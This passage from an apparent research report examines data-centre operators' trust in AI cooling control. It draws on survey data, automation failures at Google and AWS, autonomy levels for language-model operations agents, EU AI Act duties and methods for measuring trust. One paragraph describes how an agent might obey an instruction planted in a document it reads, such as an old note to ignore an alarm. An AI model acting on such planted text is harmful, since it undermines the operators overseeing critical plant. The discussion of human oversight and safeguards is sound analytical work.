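The same reasoning applies to the larger fall, of 18 points. Employees of service providers, such as colocation and cloud companies, made up about 40% of the sample in 2022 and about a third in 2024, according to Uptime Institute. Even if all of them had said yes and everyone else no, that shift would explain only 7 points. Changes that Uptime does not report, such as more sceptical people choosing to take part, could still have contributed.

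The survey also covers many people besides facility operators. In 2022, critical-facilities operations staff, the closest match, were 13% of respondents. Facilities managers made up 24% and senior executives 20%, and the rest included IT staff, designers and consultants. The equivalent chart for 2026 covers 1,155 people, but only 801 owners and operators took part. The chart therefore evidently includes suppliers, and it cannot be used to tell how many plant staff answered.

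If facility operators were still 13% of the sample, about 80 of them would have answered the 2026 question about tasks. A result for that group alone would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a comparison between two years would have a margin of about 14. The published totals therefore describe the industry's managers and professionals as a whole. Engineers who have to supervise an optimiser may be more or less willing to use it than executives are.

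### Answers from vendors

Vendors are much more optimistic than operators. In 2024, 91% of the vendors Uptime surveyed thought data centres would probably use AI widely within five years to improve efficiency and availability, a share that had been steady for three years. This does not directly contradict the 58%, because vendors were predicting adoption and operators were judging whether they would trust the system. Combining the two groups would still be a mistake, because vendors have a commercial interest in the prediction.

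Vendors' own surveys need more caution. Upsite's blog post cites one by SAS, a software company, in which 80% of respondents raised concerns about privacy and security in their use of generative AI. The post doesn't identify the respondents, and their concerns were about chatbots and similar tools, so the figure is weak evidence of operators' trust in AI cooling control. Uptime also has commercial interests, because it sells certification and advice to data centres, but it publishes its questions and the number of answers, so outsiders can at least check its conclusions.

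### Less hope of preventing human error

Uptime also asks which benefits people see in using AI in their operations. The share who chose a lower risk of human error was 55% in 2024, 51% of 633 respondents in 2025 and 40% of 618 in 2026. The fall from 2025 to 2026 is too large to dismiss as chance, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 16 points.

The share of respondents who expected AI to make staff more productive rose from 45% in 2024 to 51% in 2026. The most common expected benefit in 2026 was still a more efficient building, chosen by 52%, down from 58% in 2025.

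Vendors often argue that automation removes human error. This argument seems to be becoming less persuasive, even though respondents still think people make mistakes. Among those who had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact, 89% told Uptime in 2026 that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. They may see AI as another system that people have to configure and manage, but Uptime did not ask about this.

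Most respondents also trust their plant's data. When Uptime first asked in 2026, 93% were very or mostly confident that data from their sensors, software and equipment was accurate, and 86% that it was complete. Poor data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they give for refusing automatic control. About 69% did not choose equipment control, but only 7% doubted the accuracy of their data. If much the same people answered both questions, at least 62% declined to let AI control equipment even though they were confident in the readings it would use.

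That confidence may be misplaced. Donnellan and colleagues report that many operators privately admit they don't trust their operational data, because of unreliable old systems and equipment that cannot share information. Luo and colleagues found drifting and stuck sensors when they prepared two buildings for learned control. A site may discover such faults only when software starts to depend on the readings.

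### Why trust may have fallen

Analysts at Uptime often blame chatbots for the fall in operators' trust. The 2023 survey, which recorded the largest fall, ran from February to April, according to APMdigest, and was the first since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Chris Brown, Uptime's chief technology officer, told FOSS Force that generative AI sometimes gets things "spectacularly wrong", and that operators imagine the same mistakes in a system that controls critical equipment. If he is right, operators are judging cooling optimisers by the errors of a different technology, since most optimisers do not generate text and some are older than chatbots.

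The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit anything else that changed between the two surveys. The results by task provide little evidence for it. Writing procedures is the task that most obviously suits a chatbot, and support for it stayed at 55% in 2026, even though Donnellan and colleagues thought reports of AI errors had made operators more cautious that year. The 2026 survey did not specify a type of AI. Uptime could test the explanation by asking a random half of respondents about "AI" and the other half about machine-learning software that adjusts cooling within fixed limits. If chatbots are the problem, the second group should be more willing.

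Operators may also be disappointed with hype more generally. Donnellan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the industry had heard similar promises about digital twins, connected sensors and data-centre management software, which had produced modest results. But expectations of AI and trust in it have not always moved together. The share of respondents who thought AI would reduce their staff within five years fell from 34% in 2020 to 19% in 2022, while trust rose from 49% in 2021 to 57% in 2022, by Uptime's original figures.

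Many respondents may never have used the software they were asked about. Uptime Institute's *Operators' trust in AI drops* (2023) reported that most AI in data-centre management only advised people, for example by finding anomalies or predicting maintenance. Smolaks reported in 2025 that colocation and cloud companies were running some of the most advanced pilots. An engineer at a bank's own data centre might therefore have known of AI control only from news reports.

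Uptime's analysts disagree about how experience with AI affects operators' trust in it. In 2024 they wrote that operators seemed to trust AI less as they learned more about it, but in 2026 they expected opinions to change as operators tried specialist tools. The published totals do not show which view is right because they combine users and non-users. Comparing the two groups would not settle the question either, since people who already trust AI are more likely to install it. For example, Weinschenk cites another Uptime survey from 2024, in which almost half of the operators that had deployed AI said predictive maintenance was driving their use of it. Predictive maintenance is also one of the tasks for which AI is most trusted, but that trust could have either led to its use or resulted from it. The best test would be to survey the same staff before a site introduces an optimiser and again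 a year later.

Donnellan and colleagues also blame a shortage of published cases. They wrote in 2026 that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and that those that do keep their results private to protect a competitive advantage. The shortage could help explain why trust in equipment control is low, but it does little to explain the fall. In 2024, when trust had dropped to 58%, the analysts described case studies as becoming more accessible, and Smolaks and colleagues had just published a report on systems already in use. However, most such accounts depend on vendors, so operators may reasonably have given them little weight.

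Respondents may be judging the risks sensibly. A person has time to notice a wrong alarm ranking, whereas a wrong setpoint changes the plant. The order of the tasks broadly follows this difference. Smolaks lists loss of control, opaque decisions, unclear accountability and harm to staff skills among the common objections, and earlier research gives grounds for all four. Donnellan and colleagues add that network connections bring security risks and that the control software is another point of failure.

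Staffing fits this explanation less well. Fewer respondents would let AI arrange shifts than control equipment, although a bad rota is usually easier to correct than an overheated room. Donnellan and colleagues found this surprising because shift-planning software is widely available. Respondents may be concerned less about technical risk than about responsibility, if they think a manager should answer personally for decisions about people.

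Uptime Institute (2024) offers subscribers breakdowns by region, type of organisation and size of data centre, which could show whether trust fell everywhere or mainly in a few groups. If trust fell most where outages cost the most, that would support the idea that respondents were weighing risk, but not that they weighed it correctly, which depends on how often the software fails and how well staff recover. Vigilent told Smolaks that its product had never caused an outage, and credited safeguards that restore full cooling if the AI has a problem, but an opinion survey cannot verify that claim.

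## Software agents in live operations, 2016 to 2026

Companies that run large online services also have to decide whether software may act on their computers or only advise, and they have automated much more than most facility teams. In what Google calls site reliability engineering, software engineers do the work of system administrators and automate as much of it as they can. These engineers can often undo a mistake faster than a facility operator can cool an overheated room, so cooling teams can learn more from their methods than from their results.

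### Automation written by its users

*The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book, describes the team that ran the database for Google's advertising business. When a main copy of the database failed, engineers switched to a standby by hand, which took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2008 the team started moving the database to Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg often moved a job to another machine once or twice a week. With that many manual switches, the database would have been available at most 99% of the time.

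Each switch had to take less than 30 seconds, which no person could manage. The team wrote a program called Decider, which met that target 95% of the time, and the team's routine work fell by 95%. But developers had to change all the applications that used the database to cope with frequent short interruptions.

Google had more trouble automating the setup of new clusters (large groups of machines). At first, each service team wrote and ran its own installation scripts. The scripts were accurate, but the work was slow because people did it in their spare time. Google then had a single "turnup team" run all the scripts, which was faster for a while. But the underlying systems changed more than a thousand times a day, and the people running the scripts no longer knew those systems well enough to spot missing steps. The service teams did, but had little reason to maintain scripts they no longer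 ran. Setup became slow and inaccurate, and Google returned the responsibility to the service teams. The chapter concludes that "the most functional tools are usually written by those who use them".

The vendor of a cooling optimiser, much like the turnup team, may not know when the systems its software controls have changed. Shift engineers know when somebody has replaced a pump or moved a sensor, so they need a quick way to change the software's limits themselves.

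Automation at Google also once erased a storage cluster that held several petabytes of data. Engineers had left the first disk of each machine unused to make the cluster faster. A year later, a program took the unused first disks as a sign that the machines were empty and wiped every machine in the cluster. Google had live copies of the data elsewhere. The program had followed its rule correctly, but the rule was no longer safe. In a cooling plant, software that treats a zero flow reading as a sign that a pump is off could make a similar mistake after a contractor disconnects the flow meter.

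According to the chapter, automation that runs only every few months is fragile because people have few chances to discover its faults. Fallback control in a data centre has the same weakness unless staff test it regularly.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

At 11.48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database at Amazon's Virginia sites on which many of its other services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud business, the cause was a fault in the automation that maintains the database's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. One program regularly wrote new plans listing the addresses to use. Three identical programs applied these plans independently, so that the service would survive if one of them failed. The fault developed as follows:

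1. One of the three programs ran unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only before it started.
2. A second program applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow program overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second program deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for the database.

None of the three programs could then apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2.25 a.m. The case fits Perrow's argument about redundancy, since the fault could happen only because more than one program was applying plans.

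The database's recovery set off further failures, and the disruption did not end until 2.20 p.m.

| Automated system | What went wrong | What engineers did | What AWS announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS automation | It deleted the plan in use and could not recover | Repaired it by hand | It had disabled the automation worldwide and would fix the fault before turning it back on |
| Manager of physical servers | Its tasks expired before it could finish them, so the queue kept growing | Limited new work and restarted selected machines | It was building tests of the recovery process |
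| Load-balancer failover | It removed healthy capacity because of misleading health checks | Disabled it at 9.36 a.m. and restored it at 2.09 p.m. | It would limit how much capacity the failover can remove |

Engineers had no established procedure for the server manager's failure. They tried several remedies before they began the restarts at 4.14 a.m., and the manager had recovered by 5.28 a.m.

AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond. During the outage the system responded, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Fallback control in a cooling plant can fail similarly if it takes over when a sensor stops reporting but not when the sensor is stuck at a plausible value.

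Two simple safeguards could protect cooling control from weaknesses like those at AWS. Each setpoint command could carry an expiry time, so that a delayed command cannot replace a newer one. A site could limit how many chillers the software may stop within an hour, whatever its sensors indicate.

### What a language-model agent changes

Amazon's DNS automation followed fixed steps, whereas a language-model agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, describes a faulty new version of a payment service that keeps too much data in memory. As memory fills, payments slow down, customers' checkouts retry, and the extra traffic makes the delay worse. Conventional monitoring would raise an alarm about slow checkouts. An agent could trace the delay to the payment service,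 look up recent changes, find the new version and propose going back to the old one. Restarting the service might also stop the alarm, but only until the memory filled up again.

An agent's authority is separate from its skill at diagnosis. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, the agent's decision at time t is d(t), which may be a query, a test, a request for help or an action a(t). If it is an action, it must satisfy:

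a(t) ∈ A(t)

A(t) is the set of actions the agent may take without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent more confident in its diagnosis, but it cannot add actions to this set. If the set does not include restarting a chiller, the agent has to ask a human first, even if it is 99% certain that a restart is the right remedy.

Agents can also be right for the wrong reasons. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 test cases, agents' accuracy was 76.0% for naming the faulty service, 61.5% when they also had to show a verified path from cause to effect, and 20.7% for finding the complete set of causes. Better models will probably raise these scores, but an operator who checks only whether the agent named the right service will tend to trust it too much.

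Written procedures can help agents find faults. In another test that the survey cites, an agent that followed operating procedures located 64% of faults, and one without them located 36%. Facility teams already write such procedures, so their most experienced engineers could influence how an agent investigates. However, text also creates a new risk, because an agent may treat something it reads as an instruction. For example, it might obey a contractor's old note to ignore an alarm, when it should treat the note only as information about the past.

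### More authority, weaker evidence

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out Google's scale of autonomy for these agents. Zhao and colleagues use the same labels for different amounts of authority. They also audited 22 systems based on language models and classified each by what it did when researchers evaluated it.

| What the software may do | Google's level | Zhao and colleagues' level | Systems in the audit |
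|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the information it receives and give advice | L1 | L1 | 14 |
| Choose its own queries but change nothing | L1 | L2 | 6 |
| Carry out an action once a person approves it | L2 | L3 | 0 |
| Carry out pre-approved actions by itself | L3 | L4 | 2 |
| Plan and carry out its own response to an unfamiliar incident | L4 | No equivalent | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, for an untested idea, to E4, for a controlled comparison in live operation. Tests on prepared data count as E1, replays of real incidents as E2, and deployments or user studies as E3. An E3 result can show that people use a system, but not that it improves outcomes.

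Nissist and STRATUS were the two systems that could act by themselves. Nissist had been tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS only in interactive tests. Neither had E4 evidence. The only E4 result in the wider literature is for Narya, an older system that moves or protects virtual machines when it predicts a hardware failure. Its developers could measure results over 15 months because it chose from a small set of actions.

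Evidence is scarcest for the most powerful systems because testing them live exposes customers to the errors that researchers want to count. A data-centre company testing a cooling agent has the same problem, and could likewise start with one frequent, reversible action. The audit also found no system at the approval stage, so hardly any published evidence supports the arrangement that many companies regard as the natural next step.

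Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies treat any increase in an agent's authority as reversible. If people start overriding the agent more often, or if the measurements it relies on change, it should go back to monitoring without acting until new tests justify its authority. Replacing the main temperature sensors would be a good reason to return a cooling agent to monitoring.

### How companies grant authority

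Google's AI Operator responds first to many alarms. It investigates several possible causes at once, displays its reasoning and chooses a remedy. Engineers must approve the remedy for critical operations, but the agent acts without approval in minor incidents. If the alarm persists, the agent investigates again. If it cannot find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

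A separate control program carries out the changes. It first does a dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident and does not clash with another change, and assesses the current risk. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on a quiet morning but dangerous at a regional peak, so the program can withdraw the agent's permission to act alone and refer the decision to an engineer. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause all agents' actions or revoke their autonomy across the company. This caution means engineers receive approval requests mostly when conditions are unusual and the decision is hard.

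Companies that run data-centre buildings have been even more cautious. In October 2026 Aligned, a US data-centre company, announced it was deploying Phaidra's Prism across its sites. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Prism reads operating documents and data from the building management and power-monitoring systems. It looks for early signs of faults, helps staff find causes and answers questions in ordinary language. Prism is read-only, although Phaidra also sells software that controls cooling directly. Aligned's technology chief, Michael Welch, said Prism amplifies his teams' expertise rather than replacing it.

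The two companies' announcement quoted no facility operators and gave no results. Read-only access prevents Prism from changing settings, but an operator could still shut down the wrong pump because of a mistaken diagnosis. Other companies also still rely on people to watch their sites, as AFP found at Digital Realty's command centre.

The Register, a technology news site, surveyed 696 IT staff in April 2026 with NeuBird AI, which sells an operations agent. According to The Next Platform's *SREs To AI Agents* (2026), 73% did not use AI for operations, 19% were running pilots and 8% used it in live operation. Lack of trust was by far the most common obstacle, cited by 60%, and 59% wanted near-perfect accuracy before they would adopt AI. The survey did not establish whether the respondents' current methods would meet that standard.

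A survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks suggests that many organisations have been less careful. Wagner (2026) reports in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* that companies let agents change software and live systems but cannot trace what they do or stop them quickly. Telecoms companies had the strictest controls on software changes, gave agents the most freedom and worried least. The two surveys asked about different uses of AI, and each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem it found. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how much authority agents have, and neither covers facility operators in particular.

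### The dispute over manual skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that as AI takes over routine repairs, "attempting to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to design the limits on agents, check the examples used to test them and supervise their behaviour. This is partly because they expect AI to quadruple the number of software changes, and think reviewers who tried to read every line would tire and approve changes without checking them.

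Decider is probably the best evidence for their position, because no amount of practice would let a person switch a database to its standby in 30 seconds. The 2016 chapter made the related point that when a response is well defined, it makes little sense to have someone keep pressing a button to let the system continue.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report that, in a randomised comparison, showing engineers an AI-generated explanation of an incident cut the average time to contain it by 10%. Dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut that time by about 44% in the incidents they support. Engineers were still deciding what to do in these cases, so the results support giving them better information but don't support letting their skills lapse. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but the paper reports no success rate for it.

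The case for practice rests on Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they do not use. Google accepted this argument in its 2016 chapter, which recommended regular drills. Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* mentions one such drill, the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers role-play their response to an incident. Zhao and colleagues also list the loss of practice among the established risks of automation.

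Amazon's outage is strong evidence that companies still need people who can take over from the automation. The DNS automation could not repair itself, and engineers had no written procedure for the server manager. But the outage does not show that unpractised engineers would have done worse, because there was no comparison group. The evidence that people do worse without practice comes mainly from the experiments on degrees of automation, and researchers dispute how far those apply to professionals.

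Google's plan also depends on engineers' expertise, which it might erode. Engineers have to handle the incidents that AI Operator cannot diagnose, which are likely to be the hardest. When they solve an incident, the software describes how they did it, and they accept, change or reject the description. Google uses the verified descriptions as "golden" examples to measure its agents. If engineers solve fewer incidents themselves, they will produce fewer new examples and may become worse at judging the agents' answers.

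Much of the disagreement depends on which skills people mean. Typing a long series of commands quickly is probably not worth preserving. Amazon's engineers instead needed to find the fault, reduce the load and decide what to restart first. Drills can teach these skills without anyone giving up automation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google is large enough to test its reliability practices experimentally, but they report no test comparing teams that drill often with teams that do not.

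Google's argument is weakest for facility operators. A person cannot manually maintain the hundreds of thousands of DNS records that DynamoDB uses, but a trained person can open a valve or restart a chiller, as Microsoft's staff had to do in Sydney. Facility teams therefore have good reason to keep practising manual control, even if Google is right about its own engineers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

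The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its strictest operating duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes its list of such infrastructure from an earlier directive that covers data-centre and cloud companies.

An energy-saving cooling optimiser is probably not a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant solely to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work do not qualify. The original Act lists fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component.

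There is some doubt about whether cooling software is high-risk, because the amended definition in *AI Act Documents* also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. A cooling failure can damage servers, though a reliable fallback would reduce that danger. The provider's stated purpose also matters. A vendor that sold its optimiser as protection against overheating would find it harder to argue that the software has no safety function. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of high-risk systems, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes as a "narrow gateway" for infrastructure AI. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that human involvement does not exempt a system under the draft. Keeping software in advisory mode would therefore not be enough to avoid the high-risk rules.

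Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so direct control with a working override could comply. It also does not explicitly require anyone to be able to run the plant by hand.

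These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. McCann FitzGerald says that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An optimiser installed in 2026 might therefore remain exempt for years, but it could lose the exemption if its vendor later upgraded it from giving advice to controlling equipment directly.

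Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide or use AI systems of any risk level have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which they were previously required to ensure. For many sites with a cooling optimiser, this may be the Act's main requirement concerning the optimiser's operators.

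## How trust is measured where failure is costly

It is hard to measure whether an operator trusts a cooling optimiser as much as it deserves. Researchers have tried several methods since the 1980s, but these do not all measure the same thing. Most work best with many participants or frequent failures, whereas data centres have few operators and infrequent failures.

### Simulated plants and direct observation

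In the pasteurisation experiments, researchers could deliberately cause a fault and watch how people responded. Everyone faced the same fault while little else changed, so such experiments give strong evidence that faults reduce trust. Because the stakes are low, some experimenters have added artificial risks. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that paid bonuses for good performance and others in which participants lost 30 seconds each time they checked the automation's advice.

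Researchers who observe people at work can study decisions with real consequences, but they cannot control events. IBM's researchers filmed administrators to learn what their work involved. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) instead used observation to measure how much 21 railway signallers in four UK control centres relied on software that sets routes for trains according to the timetable. The signallers could block the software on one section of track or set a route before it did. A researcher watched each signaller from 4.30 to 6 p.m. and noted every five seconds whether he was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling.

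On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening. People at the same desk differed widely despite almost identical traffic. Signallers' overall trust in the software was neutral, yet only one chose not to use it. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they trusted the software and understood how it worked, but they did not rate its competence significantly higher. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than reliability in such workplaces, where the equipment has to be reliable anyway.

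This is plausible, but the main comparison was between eight signallers and five. Testing 19 questionnaire statements against three kinds of activity makes 57 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, so there is probably a real pattern, but the study cannot show which statements matter most. Signallers who rarely intervene may also just assume that they understand the software. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that observation does not show why things happen. They could not explain why one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, at the same desk and with no disruption. The observer also slightly affected the results, because she had to count signallers' conversations with her as time unrelated to signalling.

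### Models of acceptance

Fred Davis, an information-systems researcher, proposed the technology acceptance model in 1989. It predicts that people will intend to use a system if they think it will help them do their job and take little effort. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with seven others. Their version adds practical support from the organisation and social influence, meaning whether people who matter to the user think they should use the system. The strength of these effects can depend on age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary.

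These models are useful for finding ordinary obstacles, such as poor ease of use. Google's operators, for example, complained about the effort of carrying out the software's advice. But neither model includes trust or the consequences of failure among its main factors. Both also rely on questionnaires about what people believe and intend, and people who like a system may give favourable answers to every question. A more basic problem is that a shift engineer may have no choice about using an optimiser. If managers have decided that it will run, her intention to use it is a poor guide to whether she will override it.

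### A trust scale built from words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most widely used trust questionnaire for automation from people's judgements of words, because they thought earlier questionnaires depended too much on their designers' theories (*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, 1998). Seven students of linguistics or English described trust and judged 138 words, which led to a list of 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. In the last stage, participants judged how similar 30 of the words were to each other. The researchers sorted these words into 12 groups by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. A journal published the scale in 2000.

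People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers reverse the ratings for the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, then average all 12 ratings to get a single score.

Some statements in Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire fit a cooling optimiser badly. An engineer may not know how to judge whether an optimiser is "underhanded", and her familiarity with it does not necessarily indicate trust, since she can know it very well and still distrust it. Jian and colleagues wanted further tests of whether people's trust ratings and their use of a system both fall as the system gets worse.

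Trust and distrust were treated as opposites because ratings of how close words are in meaning to "trust" and to "distrust" had a correlation of about −0.95. It is unsurprising that words close in meaning to "trust" are far from "distrust", and this does not rule out an engineer trusting an optimiser with fan speeds while actively distrusting it during a restart.

The answers may also be too favourable. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original scale skews towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The wording could cause this, and so could the fixed order, which puts every negative statement first. An average of 5 out of 7 therefore does not prove that a company's staff trust an optimiser. Comparing two sites that used the same form is safer, provided the bias affects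 both equally.

### Advice since 2021

Kohn and colleagues reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust in automation. Researchers most commonly used questions they had written for their own study, often just one. Results from different questions are hard to compare, as the change in Uptime's wording showed. Kohn and colleagues recommend choosing measures that are clearly about trust, relating them to a model of trust, and checking what each one measures. They also advise using several measures and expecting the results to differ, since an engineer's opinion of an optimiser's competence, her trust in it and her reliance on it may not match.

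Later work has focused on how to score the 12 statements. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, each behaving either well or badly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers much better than a single score, and the researchers strongly advise against combining the two.

A combined score can hide the difference between an indifferent engineer and a deeply divided one. Suppose one engineer answers 4 to every statement. Another averages 6 on the seven trust statements and 6.8 on the five distrust statements, perhaps because the optimiser is excellent on most nights and alarming on a few. Reversing her distrust answers gives an average of 1.2, so her combined score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 1.2) ÷ 12 = 4, the same as the first engineer's.

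The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is inconclusive. All the distrust statements are negative, so some of the difference may come from how people respond to negative wording. However, trust correlated moderately with positive feelings (0.41), while distrust had only a weak negative correlation with them (−0.17), which is harder to explain by wording alone. Reporting both scores is safer and takes no extra effort.

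The twelve-question scale is too long to use on every shift. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, developed a three-question version that predicted people's intentions to follow an AI's recommendations in much the same way as the full scale. Their validation relied on what people said they would do, and in the first study participants only read descriptions of the systems. The short version is practical for tracking changes in trust within a shift team, but researchers still need to compare its results with what operators do.

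Physical measurements can track trust without interrupting people. Kohn and colleagues think eye tracking is the most useful of these, because people tend to look less often at automation they trust. They advise against using heart rate or sweating as the main measure. Eye tracking would suit a remote command centre better than a site where operators walk around for much of the shift.

### Interviews followed by a survey

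People may find it easier to describe an occasion when they refused to rely on a system than to rate how much they trust it in general. Researchers have collected such accounts since the 1950s using the critical-incident technique. Thielsch (2018), in *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace*, combined this technique with a survey, an approach that data-centre researchers could copy.

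The study began with interviews of 30 professionals, each from a different organisation. Interviewers asked them to recall a situation in which they had relied heavily on a work system, and kept asking until they could remember no more. They then repeated the process for situations in which the professionals had distrusted a system. The interviews produced 111 incidents. Two people independently sorted the reasons for trust and distrust, and their results agreed closely.

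Unreliability made up 52% of participants' reasons for distrusting a system, but reliability made up only 25% of their reasons for trusting one. Being involved in the system's introduction, or knowing about its background, accounted for 17% of the reasons for trust and 6% of those for distrust. A few people said they trusted a system because they had no alternative, which is closer to reliance than to trust. When describing the effects of distrust, participants often mentioned finding another way to do the task, much as California's grid controllers did.

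Thielsch then tested these findings in an online survey that randomly assigned each person to recall an incident of either trust or distrust. 179 people gave usable answers. The strongest predictors of both were the system's reliability and the credibility of its information. A model combining these with three weaker factors explained 60% of the variation in trust, but the equivalent model for distrust explained only 25%.

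The interviews and the survey made up for each other's weaknesses. Thielsch added credibility to the survey because earlier researchers considered it important, although no interviewee had mentioned it. The interviews identified factors, such as the skill and attitude of colleagues who enter the data, that are missing from a well-known model of how people use information systems, which also omits trust.

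The survey still depended on memory. About half of the trust incidents had happened within the past week, compared with 15% of the distrust incidents. The groups may also have become less alike as people dropped out, since 39% of those assigned to recall trust gave usable answers, but only 27% of those assigned to recall distrust. At a data centre, researchers could reduce the reliance on memory by checking each remembered incident against the control system's records.

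### Two operators who both accept 80%

Control systems already record many of the actions researchers use to gauge trust, such as accepting advice, switching software off or checking its work. Collecting these records does not interrupt operators, but they are easy to misread. Accepting advice quickly may be a sign of trust, while responding slowly to an alarm may be a sign of too much trust. A busy operator may leave the software on because she has no time to do anything else. Kohn and colleagues therefore advise combining records of behaviour with direct questions.

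The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that an operator accepts, is especially misleading. Suppose an optimiser makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 good and 50 bad. The table compares two operators with a third who accepts every recommendation.

| Operator | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 760 of 950 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 80% | 77% |
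| B | 795 of 950 (84%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 80% | 84% |
| C | 950 of 950 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 100% | 95% |

Operators A and B accept the optimiser's recommendations at the same rate, but A accepts bad ones as often as good ones, so A's checking adds nothing. B rejects 45 of the 50 bad recommendations. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would think the two trusted the optimiser equally well.

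Counting correct decisions does not solve the problem, because it ranks C first even though all 50 of C's errors are bad settings that reach the plant. B makes 160 errors, but 155 of them are refusals of good advice, which usually just waste energy. B does better than C if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than about 3.4 times as much as refusing a good one (155 ÷ 45), as is often the case in a data centre, where a bad setting may overheat a room. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for good and bad advice separately, along with the cost of each kind of error.

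Someone also has to decide which recommendations were good. If an operator rejects one, nobody can observe its effect. A digital twin can estimate that effect, and experienced engineers can judge the recommendation without knowing whether the operator accepted it, but either may be wrong.

The records are even harder to interpret under direct control. An operator who overrides two actions on a shift has not necessarily approved the other 142, since she may never have looked at them. Recording when she opened the optimiser's display would help.

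### Obstacles at live sites

A data-centre company that lets researchers study its control room takes a risk and may gain little. Organisations that operate spacecraft have a similar problem. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, note that the consequences of mistakes in orbit, such as a collision that leads to more collisions, discourage people from launching a prototype just to test it. They add that several groups have to trust such a system, including its developers, operators and the people who use its results. In a data centre, these groups would include the vendor, the shift team and the tenants, and a manager's permission does not guarantee that any of them will cooperate.

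Confidentiality is hard to protect in a small team. At a site with four team leads, a quotation from "a team lead on nights" might identify the speaker to every colleague. The company may also worry that a tenant will read a published near miss as evidence of a broken service-level agreement. Researchers can combine results from several sites and leave out dates, though this removes details that other operators would find useful.

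Small teams also limit the statistics. Colleagues at one site share managers, equipment and stories, so their answers tend to be alike. For a simple comparison between sites, the number of independent people to which a sample is equivalent is roughly:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of people, m is the number at each site, and ρ measures how alike colleagues are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 15 operators at each of eight sites and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 120 ÷ 3.8, or about 32.

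There are fewer serious faults to study than operators. If each site had two a year, eight sites would have about 24 in 18 months, and many of these would occur before the software was in control. The rest would differ too much for a fair comparison of how people responded.

Operators who know researchers are watching may follow procedures more carefully than usual, or leave the software on to please their managers. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing the control system's records from weeks with and without an observer.

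The most useful records may belong to the vendor, which can choose what to release. A site should negotiate access to them before installation, while it can still refuse to buy. The contract could give an independent researcher a complete record of the software's decisions and failures, including any periods when staff had switched it off.

### A study that eight sites could run

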